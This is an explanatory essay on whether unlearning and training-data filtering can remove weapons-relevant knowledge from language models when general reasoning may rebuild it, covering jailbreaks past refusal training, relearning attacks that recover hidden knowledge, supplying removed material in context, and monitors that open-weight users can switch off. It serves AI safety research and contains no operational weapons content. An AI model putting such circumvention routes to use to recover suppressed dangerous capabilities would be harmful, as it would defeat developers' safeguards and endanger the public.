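# Can a dangerous capability be removed from an AI model if general competence can rebuild it?

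## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a model can learn it along with everything else. To remove this knowledge, a developer can try to erase it from a finished model or keep the relevant texts out of the training data. Both methods aim for a model that lacks the knowledge, rather than one that has it and declines to share it. Removal may not limit what the model can do, because the model keeps a great deal of harmless knowledge and general competence (broad skill in reasoning, reading and problem solving), which may be enough to rebuild what was removed.

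### Weights and context

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, software gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the actual next token more probable. Even research models are large. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens.

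A trained model can name the capital of France, although it contains no labelled entry for France to delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a company can find and delete a customer's record in a database, but nobody can cleanly pick out and delete one piece of information in a set of weights.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its context changes from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model receives while in use, including the user's question, any documents the user attaches and any pages a search tool returns. If someone attaches the manual for a washing machine released last month, the model can answer questions about the machine even though its weights contain nothing about it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts information in the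 weights, in the prompt and in retrievable documents all as knowledge.

Removing knowledge from a model affects only what is stored in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues kept certain biology information out of their models' training data and found that the models could still use that information when it appeared in the context.

### Refusal, unlearning and data filtering

Refusal training, the most common safeguard, leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, until it declines similar requests on its own. A user can still get at the knowledge with a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave this as a main reason to prefer unlearning, since even a successful jailbreak gets nothing useful from a model that has lost the knowledge.

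Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. The developer needs a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from research papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and used general encyclopaedia text as the retain set.

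Gradient ascent, a common kind of unlearning, reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on the forget set instead of lowering it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports that the plain version easily damages the rest of the model. Researchers therefore usually add a second objective to maintain the model's normal performance on the retain set, and they have devised variants that raise the error more gently.

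Another common kind of method scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. As a model reads, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, which later layers work from. Li and colleagues trained models so that text resembling the forget set produced numbers close to a fixed random pattern, while text from the retain set produced the same numbers as before. On Zephyr-7B, a small model, accuracy on their biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where blind guessing gives 25%. The overall score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but scores on its virology and computer security sections dropped sharply. The retain set was based on an encyclopaedia, which gave the method little information about where introductory virology ends and dangerous virology begins.

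Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. When they trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's internal numbers, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But the method had altered just three layers, and they conceded that it perhaps obscures knowledge more than it erases it. Later work has mostly supported that doubt. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, conclude that such methods typically mask a capability and leave intact most of what produces it. Many unlearning methods hide knowledge that later training brings back. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, judge that tests on a model still cannot establish removal once one accounts for later updates and the outside stores of information that a system draws on.

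Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of keywords to pick out documents with two or more suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to select which of those to drop. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. Developers can apply such a filter to the main training run and also to a shorter late phase that uses a larger share of high-quality and specialised text.

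Filtering is still imprecise. The stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords caught, about 8% of documents in the main run and 9% in the late phase. When the classifier was used in the late phase, it cleared nearly half of the documents caught, so the stricter filter was discarding a good deal of ordinary science. A developer also has to decide what to leave out before training begins, and can change that decision only by training again. How long the model's ignorance lasts under further training has to be measured.

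### The retrained model as a standard

Researchers do have a precise idea of what perfect unlearning would be. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set it out as follows. Let D be the full training data and F the forget set, a definite part of D. Now imagine training a fresh model, by the same procedure, on D without F. Unlearning is exact if its result is statistically indistinguishable from that fresh model. The comparison has to be statistical because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data give somewhat different weights. Exactness is rarely attainable for large models, so most work settles for an approximate version:

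distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

Here τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. The distance can be between the two models' weights or between their behaviour, and several measures of it are reasonable. The comparison is always with the model never trained on F.

This standard grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers commonly read it as applying to models trained on the data, although Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still debate this. The standard fits such requests well. Someone can list the records in the forget set, and the person's complaint is that the company used them, so training a model without them fully resolves the complaint. Retraining for every request would cost far too much, so researchers looked for cheaper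 procedures with the same result. Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable pieces of data.

Dangerous capabilities fit much less well, first because it is hard to decide what belongs in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a request to forget how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. This is a policy decision that the training data can't settle. A few items are easy to list, and Bogen and colleagues mention the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but they add that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Hardly anyone would want a model without high-school chemistry. Li and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice. They wrote test questions on chemical weapons but did not try to make models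 unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

Even with a perfectly drawn forget set, a model that meets the retraining standard may still have the unwanted capability, because the standard requires only that it match a model retrained without that set, and the retrained model may have the capability too. Bogen and colleagues give a harmless example. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, which exclude Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the training data included people's personal photographs with the character in them. This meets the retraining standard, since the excluded images played no part. But a developer worried about weapons cares much more about what a model can do than about which documents it learned from.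 Shumailov and colleagues argue that no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material, and that even such a model is inadequate if a user can describe the missing concept in the context. A model trained on filtered data meets the standard from the start, at least for the documents the filter caught, but the argument that erased knowledge can be rebuilt still applies to it.

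Bogen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the use of one name for two goals: removing the influence of particular training data from the weights, and suppressing certain content in the model's outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other, because a model may still hold information that is suppressed in its outputs, and may produce content very similar to data it was never trained on.

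Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction between existing methods, classing gradient ascent as an attempt at real removal and the scrambling of representations as suppression. They suggest that suppression may be enough when the concern is harmful knowledge. That is plausible for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where it can also screen inputs and outputs. It is much less plausible for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model, but much of the literature uses it more loosely, sometimes even for refusal training.

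### Knowledge and capability

These difficulties come from the difference between knowing something and being able to do something. A recipe, for example, is knowledge that someone can write down, pass on or cross out. Being able to cook is a capability that draws on many recipes, a sense of how heat, salt and fat behave, and the habit of tasting along the way. Memorizing two hundred recipes is therefore not enough to make someone a good cook, and a good cook who has lost the recipe for onion soup can probably still make it.

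Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between knowledge and capability for language models. Knowledge, such as a fact or a pattern, tends to be localised, whereas a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together and is spread more widely through the weights. Unlearning and filtering both work from texts, so they directly target knowledge, and a developer who uses them for safety hopes that removing the knowledge will also remove the capability. A further complication is that the capability is often that of a person using the model. Bogen and colleagues observe that whether someone could produce a dangerous substance with a model's help depends partly on what that person already knows.

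### Proxy tests

Testing for dangerous knowledge is difficult because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help the people it was meant to hinder. Companies and governments have private tests, but outside researchers cannot use them to compare methods. Li and colleagues therefore built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything it judged sensitive. WMDP is now commonly used to evaluate both unlearning and filtering.

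The proxy's value depends on how well it tracks the dangerous knowledge it stands in for. Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence from 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one small model and one subject, and the private questions tested recall in the same way as the public ones.

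Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The first claim now looks too strong. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a measure of suppression, since it involves no comparison with a retrained model and a low score cannot distinguish absent knowledge from hidden knowledge. Models can also raise their scores by exploiting shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, and O'Brien and colleagues prepared altered versions of the biology questions to guard against this. The objection that matters most for rebuilding comes from Bogen and colleagues, who note that a multiple-choice test gives a model no occasion to reason at length from material a user supplies. A model could therefore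 score near chance on WMDP and still work out a good deal when given the right documents.

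## The argument that erased knowledge can be rebuilt

The argument that a model can rebuild what its developers removed has four premises:

1. The parts that support dangerous knowledge are useful for other things, so developers keep them.
2. A competent model can combine those parts into the knowledge the developer removed.
3. This is cheap, and it gets cheaper as models improve.
4. What the model rebuilds in this way is enough for the harmful act.

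If all four premises are true, removing knowledge does not meaningfully limit what a model can do. But they may be true for some subjects and not others, so the argument could succeed for software exploits and fail for pathogens.

Premise 1 is partly empirical and partly a matter of choice, since a developer could decide to give up the useful parts. Doing so would often make the model much less useful. Anyone who writes secure software has to understand how attackers break in, and a doctor has to know which doses are dangerous. Barez and colleagues add that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them. A dangerous subject whose supporting parts have few other uses would be a counterexample, and so would a way to remove those parts with little loss of useful ability.

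Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, come fairly close to the second of these, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medicine out of the training data while trying to keep biology. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, got a little worse at biology and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences. A developer can therefore remove a whole field with modest damage to a neighbouring one. Models of that size are too weak to show whether a more capable one could reason its way from biology back to medicine.

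The other premises are empirical. Premise 2 is false if competent models, given all the supporting parts and plenty of time to think, still do not rebuild the missing knowledge. Testing premise 3 means running the same experiment on increasingly capable models and recording the resources each success requires. The premise is false if those requirements stay high or rise. No question-and-answer test can settle premise 4. It is false if people who have the rebuilt knowledge still cannot carry out the act, for example because the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down.

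### Cats, tigers and zebras

Shumailov and colleagues explain why erasure leaves so much behind with an example about animals. They treat the simplest facts as axioms and build concepts from them, as a mathematician builds theorems. There are six axioms: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. Three concepts use them:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
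- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers, and erases the concept so perfectly that the model is just like one that never read about tigers. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". The developer cannot also erase "big" and "striped" without damaging the model's harmless knowledge of zebras. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat and ask questions about it, and the model can answer them.

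Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", and they apply the word both to knowledge that a model has lost and to knowledge it never had. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and X the removed material, their claim is roughly

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

With a suitable prompt, the unlearned model answers questions about tigers much as the original did. This argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment.

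The example is weaker evidence about what a model could do on its own. The six axioms don't imply that tigers exist. Six features allow 63 combinations, and only three of them have names here. A model that has never come across a tiger has no more reason to think of a big, striped cat than of a small cat that gallops. The user picks out the right combination by describing it. So a model still has what it needs to define "tiger" after perfect erasure, but somebody has to know the definition.

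Barez and colleagues go further and suggest that a model could do the combining itself. They write that harmful capabilities may emerge "even from combinations of seemingly harmless knowledge", and warn that a model may recover what it unlearned about chemistry or cybersecurity by recombining the benign knowledge it kept. They therefore want evaluators to check both that the removed facts are gone and whether the model can get the capability back indirectly, for instance by assembling a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They describe this as an open problem, and their warning is more a hypothesis to test than an experimental finding.

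### Three ways to stop an inference

A version of the argument from an online forum on AI safety does not rely on the user's description. It uses only three facts, A, B and C, where A and B together imply C. For example, A could be "zebras are mammals", B "mammals are animals" and C "zebras are animals". A model that knows A and B and can reason will recover C while thinking about a question. Deleting C alone therefore achieves very little, and a developer who wants to remove it has three options.

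One option is to remove A or B as well. The forum author objects that this takes out more than the developer intended, since both facts are useful elsewhere. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) gives an idea of how much more. To test whether models can make discoveries, it proposes removing a known result together with its "forget-closure", which includes every paraphrase of the result, the intermediate steps that entail it and the longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. This may be feasible for a theorem with a clear list of dependencies, but for a fact about chemistry, the list could include much of the ordinary curriculum.

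The developer could instead disable the model's ability to draw inferences. That would prevent it from rebuilding the erased knowledge, but would also make it useless for almost everything else.

The remaining option is to block this one inference without affecting the rest of the model's reasoning. The author doubts this can be done reliably, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "reason normally, except about A and B" is not a simple rule. The likely result is either a shallow patch, which a carefully chosen prompt or a little further training would undo, or damage broad enough to cripple the model. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it rests on a general tendency of neural networks, not on tests of such patches. Researchers are now attempting something similar. *REDaCT* (2026) deals with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.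 Its definition of unlearning requires that the model neither reveal the forgotten information in that working nor reconstruct it there indirectly. A successful method would weaken the forum argument considerably, provided the model had stopped making the inference and not just stopped writing it down.

The author makes an exception for isolated facts. Once a stranger's date of birth has been erased, a model cannot deduce it from the facts it retains. Unlearning may therefore suit private data, obscure copyrighted works and rare facts in general.

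A little experimental evidence supports this. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes a test that Roger devised with Aghyad Deeb. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and checked whether the models also improved on other, unrelated removed facts. Such improvement would mean that the information had never left the weights. The models regained well over half of their original accuracy on the dates of historical events, general academic questions and questions from WMDP. They did not recover randomly generated birthdays, once the researchers had corrected an error in the data. Isolation may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers had taught the models those birthdays after the main training run, and facts learned late may be easier to remove.

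How far the exception covers dangerous subjects is a matter of judgement. Roger lists biology, and virology in particular, among the kinds of information that are very hard to rediscover from scratch, and known classes of software vulnerability among those that a model could probably rediscover with enough thinking time. The division makes sense because much of biology could be learned only by measurement, whereas a program's flaws follow from its code. If it is right, premise 2 is considerably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

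### Three routes to rebuilding

A model can regain removed knowledge in three ways, each requiring something different from the user. In derivation, the model works the knowledge out from what it kept, and the user needs only to ask and perhaps to pay for a long computation. In supply, the missing knowledge is added to the context. Usually the user has to find it and put it there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that online retrieval tools can also give a model capabilities it did not get from training. In further training, the user changes the weights, which requires access to them, suitable texts, computing power and some technical skill.

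Only derivation fully matches premise 2. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it in a harmless field in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, applying Yang's proposal to 20 well-known computer science algorithms. For each algorithm, they trained three open-weight models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, to stop disclosing it when asked. They then gave the models programming problems with time limits that required the missing algorithm or one about as fast. The models could run code, receive comments on failed attempts and try again. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm.

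Without hints, the three models recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms between them. Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length had solved almost all of the problems. The 11 recovered were all among the 12 with lower difficulty ratings, and no model recovered any of the six with the highest. The best of the three, Gemma-4-12B, reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network in 88% of trials, but never found Strassen's shortcut for multiplying matrices. Comments on failed attempts made success more frequent but did not add any algorithms to those that a model could recover.

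Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as a rough upper limit on what the models can derive, because unlearning may have hidden some of the algorithms without removing them. That is reasonable, but the rates could also be too low. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68% after unlearning, so some of its failures may reflect damage to its general competence. These are also small models by the standards of 2026. The results suggest that premise 2 becomes true of simple ideas before difficult ones, and it will probably become true of harder ideas as models improve.

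Yang's own version of the test would be stricter because it also removes the intermediate steps. If a model passed, that would be strong evidence for premise 2, but a failure would be little evidence against it, because developers who remove dangerous knowledge normally leave most of those steps in place.

The same experiment shows that a model can be poor at deriving something but very good at using it when told. When Zhao and colleagues described Strassen's method step by step in ordinary language, Gemma's success rate rose from zero to 88%. With hints of this kind, it recovered all 20 algorithms at least once. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that filtered models could use biology they had never learned when it appeared in the context.

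Evidence from further training is harder to interpret. A model that quickly regains an unlearned subject may have rebuilt it from related knowledge, retained it all along, or learned it again from the new text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that reproduce forgotten text after training on material only loosely related to it. A perfectly unlearned model should not do this, so the text was presumably still in the weights. But Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests give a model so much new information that they teach it the subject again.

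The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes an experiment that distinguishes hidden knowledge from fresh learning. The researchers trained two models to copy the outputs of a third, which lacked a certain capability. One started from weights that already held the capability and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the third model. Under further training, the first regained the capability rapidly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the third model did. Such fast recovery shows that unlearning was incomplete, but it doesn't show whether a model can combine harmless facts into dangerous ones.

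Developers can also make one route harder without affecting the others. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and used gradient ascent during training to suppress medical knowledge. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much further training text to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical papers as it did after filtering alone. This is a real obstacle for someone who wants to retrain the model, but it may not hinder someone who pastes a medical textbook into the context.

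Premise 3 also has to be checked separately for each route. Roger expects more powerful AI systems to be able to rediscover more of what developers remove and relearn more of it from context. That is plausible, but it is a forecast. Rathi and Radford measured something related and found the opposite trend. Filtering set their models back further as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the most strictly filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. If the larger models had been using their knowledge of biology to fill in the missing medical knowledge, the gap should have narrowed.

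Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from a few examples that slipped past the filter or came from a search tool. Even then, they expect filtering to remain useful, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject writes a great deal about it, which gives automatic monitors more to catch. Rebuilding the knowledge may therefore come to take little computation but still be likely to be detected. Monitoring helps only when someone other than the user runs the model, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can switch the monitors off.

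### Whether the user already had the knowledge

One objection is that a user who supplies the missing knowledge in the context must already have it, so the model has revealed nothing. This objection is strongest when the knowledge is hard to get. Someone who can paste in an unpublished laboratory protocol has already overcome what may be the main obstacle, and removing the protocol from the model was effective because it left that obstacle in place.

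The reply is that a model may be able to apply the knowledge better than the user could. People often have documents they cannot use. Someone with the full text of a tax code may not know what they owe, while a model that has never seen the code can read it and work out the answer. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has obtained a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere and needs a model only to explain the difficult parts. The results for Strassen's method are a harmless example. A person who cannot program gains little from a description of the method, but Gemma could usually turn one into working code.

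The user also doesn't always have to supply everything that is missing. When Zhao and colleagues gave only a general hint about the approach, Gemma recovered 14 of the 20 algorithms instead of 11. Shumailov and colleagues consider a user who contributes one small, harmless fact from which the model reaches a harmful conclusion, and they ask who would be responsible. The objection is weak in this case because the user never had the conclusion.

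Both sides are arguing about uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other sources available. One could measure what removal contributes by comparing a user who has a filtered model and the relevant document with a similar user who has an unfiltered model. If the two do equally well, the only effect of removal is that the first user had to find the document. Finding a standard textbook takes a few minutes, and a model with a search tool may do it without being asked.

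## When a removed fact follows from facts that were kept

If a removed fact follows from two facts that a model still has, the obvious remedy is to remove one of those as well. According to premise 1, developers will not do this because the supporting facts are too useful. The premise is more convincing the more facts they would have to remove. Losing two or three minor facts for each dangerous one would be a small loss, but losing most of introductory virology would be a serious one. Researchers have measured this loss most exactly for invented families, where they can list every fact and every rule of inference. The measurements for scientific knowledge are much rougher.

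### Deductive closure

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write each fact as a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object. "Ann's husband is Carl" becomes (Ann, husband, Carl). A rule says that certain facts together imply another. One of their rules is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If X's husband is Z, and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child.

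Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R the set of rules. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and that the rules cannot extend. To compute it, one applies the rules to K, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears.

Suppose a developer wants the model to lose a fact k, and an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, leaving K \ U. Unlearning is superficial if k has been removed but still belongs to Ω(K \ U, R), so that applying the rules to the remaining facts recovers it. Unlearning is deep if k is not in that closure.

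A method that wiped the whole model would satisfy this definition of deep unlearning. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a minimal deep unlearning set, U*. Removing all of U* makes k impossible to deduce, and removing only part of U* does not. They score a method by comparing what it removed with such a set:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

The vertical bars mean "the number of facts in". Recall is the share of the minimal set that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. A fact often has several minimal sets, and both scores then use the one that gives the highest recall.

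### A worked example

Suppose a model knows ten facts about a family, and the developer wants to remove the first:

1. Ann's child is Ben.
2. Ann's husband is Carl.
3. Ben's father is Carl.
4. Ann's child is Dora.
5. Ben's sister is Dora.
6. to 10. Five biographical facts, such as Ann's year of birth and Carl's job.

The two rules are the husband-and-father rule above and the rule that if Z is X's child and Y's sister, then Y is also X's child.

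After the developer deletes fact 1, it still follows from facts 2 and 3 by the husband-and-father rule, and independently from facts 4 and 5 by the sister rule. The closure of the nine remaining facts is therefore the original ten facts. To prevent this, the developer has to remove fact 1, either fact 2 or fact 3, and either fact 4 or fact 5, so there are four minimal sets to remove, each with three facts.

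| Facts removed | Can fact 1 be deduced? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/3 = 0.33 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| 1, 2 and 6 | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | No | 3/3 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| 1 to 5 | No | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

If recall is below 1, the fact can still be deduced, because one intact path is enough. A recall of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee safety, although it may make the deduction harder to find.

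Accuracy doesn't measure all the knowledge a model loses. Removing facts 1, 2 and 4 gets a perfect score on both measures, yet the model no longer knows who Ann's husband is or that she has a daughter. That loss is logically necessary, so no method could avoid it. Accuracy counts only accidental damage, which a more precise method could avoid. Premise 1 depends mainly on the necessary loss, while most experiments measure accidental damage or a mixture of the two.

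### Removing a single family fact

Wu and colleagues found existing databases of real facts too incomplete to use. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. So they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about families. They trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, until the models had memorised all of it. Then they tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, starting from the original model each time.

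Removing one fact deeply could mean removing more than ten, which is more than in the example above but still few compared with the 700 facts in the dataset. The best minimal set of facts to remove is very hard to compute in general, so the researchers used a randomised search. For more than half of the facts, the search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

Four unlearning methods were tested. Two were gradient ascent and a gentler variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO). The other two overtrain a copy of the model on the target and then push the original model in the opposite direction, either in its weights or in its choice of words. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact with little loss elsewhere, but deep unlearning was much harder. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for any of the models.

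The best result at high recall came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77% of the other facts. It lost about 160 facts to remove one, when a minimal set would have contained perhaps ten. The losses fell mostly on facts similar to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

These results are useful, but they come from old, small models that learned the facts in brief extra training. Three of the four methods did better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how the facts are connected, so unlearning one fact also affects the facts that imply it. If so, deep unlearning may get somewhat easier as models grow, although larger models will also be better at deducing a removed fact from any remaining facts that imply it.

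### Cutting the supporting paths

A developer who knows which facts support a target can put some of them in the forget set too. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They built a reference network from the seven Harry Potter novels, which were probably in the models' ordinary training data. The network had 1,862 characters, places and other entities joined by 4,122 facts. Of the facts each model had learned, they chose the 100 with the most supporting paths as targets, so these were unusually hard cases.

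A supporting path is a chain of facts that together imply the target. That Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and also Ginny's father, for instance, implies that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Wang and colleagues measured the model's confidence in each fact with multiple-choice questions, and took the confidence in a path to be that of its weakest fact. Each path then receives a score:

path score = 1 − (confidence after unlearning / confidence before)

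If the model's confidence in a path falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the path's score is 0.5. If the model gets any fact on the path wrong, or has no confidence in it, the score is 1. Effectiveness is the score averaged over each target's paths, then over all targets. To measure local utility, the researchers picked 30 facts within three steps of each target in the network, excluding the target and its supports. They then counted how often the model's answers stayed the same.

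They chose which supporting facts to remove by computing a minimum cut. A cut is a set of facts that includes at least one from every known path, so removing it breaks them all. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total weight. In Ann's family, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in fact 2, 0.6 in fact 3, 0.7 in fact 4 and 0.8 in fact 5. The minimum cut is then facts 3 and 4, which breaks both paths with a total weight of 1.3. Confidence is only a stand-in for usefulness, but weighting by it steers the cut away from the facts in which the model is most confident.

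The results for one method, a version of NPO that also trains on a retain set, were as follows.

| Facts in the forget set | Gemma: effectiveness | Gemma: local utility | Qwen: effectiveness | Qwen: local utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

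On Gemma, removing every supporting fact broke almost all the paths but also ruined the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. The minimum cut preserved most of that knowledge but left many paths partly intact. The tradeoff was much better on Qwen. A developer who checked only MMLU, a broad academic test, would hardly have noticed the damage to Gemma. Its MMLU score was 0.762 when only the targets were removed and 0.748 after the removal that cut its local utility to 0.196. Its score on a reasoning test fell more, from 0.778 to 0.662.

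The sizes of the forget sets roughly show how much else has to be removed. The minimum cut added 132 supporting facts on Gemma and 136 on Qwen, fewer than 1.5 per target, while removing every support added more than 500. So in a small fictional world, a developer can break the known paths without removing very many other facts. This counts against premise 1 in settings where someone can map the whole network.

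Part of the improvement in effectiveness came from the larger number of examples in the forget set, not from the choice of facts. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only forget set to the same 236 examples as the minimum cut, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half of the way to the cut's 0.883. The other half seems to come from aiming at the supports, which also slightly lowered local utility.

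Effectiveness also fell as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, average effectiveness across five methods with the minimum cut was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. One method dropped from almost 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues think the decline may be partly because their search found fewer of the paths behind the additional targets. That would still be a concern in practice, since a dangerous subject would contain far more than 200 facts and a developer would have to search for their supports in the same way.

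The search was incomplete even for the original 100 targets. The researchers prompted the model about each entity in turn and followed the connections in its answers. They also decoded related names that were absent from those answers but present in the model's internal layers, and this increased the number of valid paths on Gemma from 828 to 1,376. The reference network contained 2,794. Someone working on real dangerous knowledge would have no reference network to measure how much the search had missed.

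The effectiveness score measures the supporting paths, not whether the model can still state the target. A model that has stopped working can also get a perfect score. After plain gradient ascent on all the supporting facts, Gemma scored 1 for effectiveness but zero for both local utility and the reasoning test.

### Uncertain inferences and missing rules

Even rules about families have exceptions. The husband-and-father rule fails if Carl had Ben with somebody else before he met Ann. Wu and colleagues could ignore such exceptions because they wrote the rules for their invented world. In science, most inferences have exceptions, and several weak clues may add up to a strong conclusion.

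In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) allow for uncertainty by replacing the closure with a score. A judge rates how strongly the facts a model retains support the removed one, and unlearning succeeds if the rating is no higher than a chosen limit, γ. In one of their examples, the removed fact is that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but the model retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Those facts do not prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites also make craters, but few people would hesitate to conclude that it is.

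Wei and colleagues applied this to real encyclopaedia facts, testing 200 targets on each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. They gathered supporting facts up to three steps from each target and had a stronger language model rate the evidence from 0 to 5. Its ratings agreed closely with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 50 targets. Counting the supporting facts reduced the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by over 30% in more than half. Facts the model held with low confidence also contributed, so counting only high-confidence facts would overstate how well unlearning worked.

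The same experiments bear directly on premise 1. When a method preserved at least 80% of a model's knowledge in the neighbourhood of a target, most of the target's supporting facts usually survived too. When a method destroyed the supporting facts, it generally destroyed much of the neighbourhood with them. The methods could not distinguish supporting facts from other facts in the neighbourhood, and the researchers did not give them a way to do so. The judge was a stronger reasoner than the models under test, so its ratings describe what a capable reader could infer from the models' knowledge, not whether the models would make those inferences unaided.

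The many ways people reason add a complication beyond uncertainty. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions that call for six forms of inference, including joining facts in a chain, ruling out all but one of several possibilities, and working backwards from a false consequence. They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion weights and measured how much of its original accuracy each model lost.

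The losses varied widely with the form of the question. One method removed 64% of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on chain questions but only 28% on questions that required working backwards. Gradient ascent on the same model removed 89% of its accuracy on the backward questions but only 33% on questions that required ruling out alternatives. A developer who blocks one kind of inference may therefore leave another possible, and no single kind was always the hardest to block. Feng and colleagues also found that the apparent success of unlearning varies considerably between tasks, and they warn that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked.

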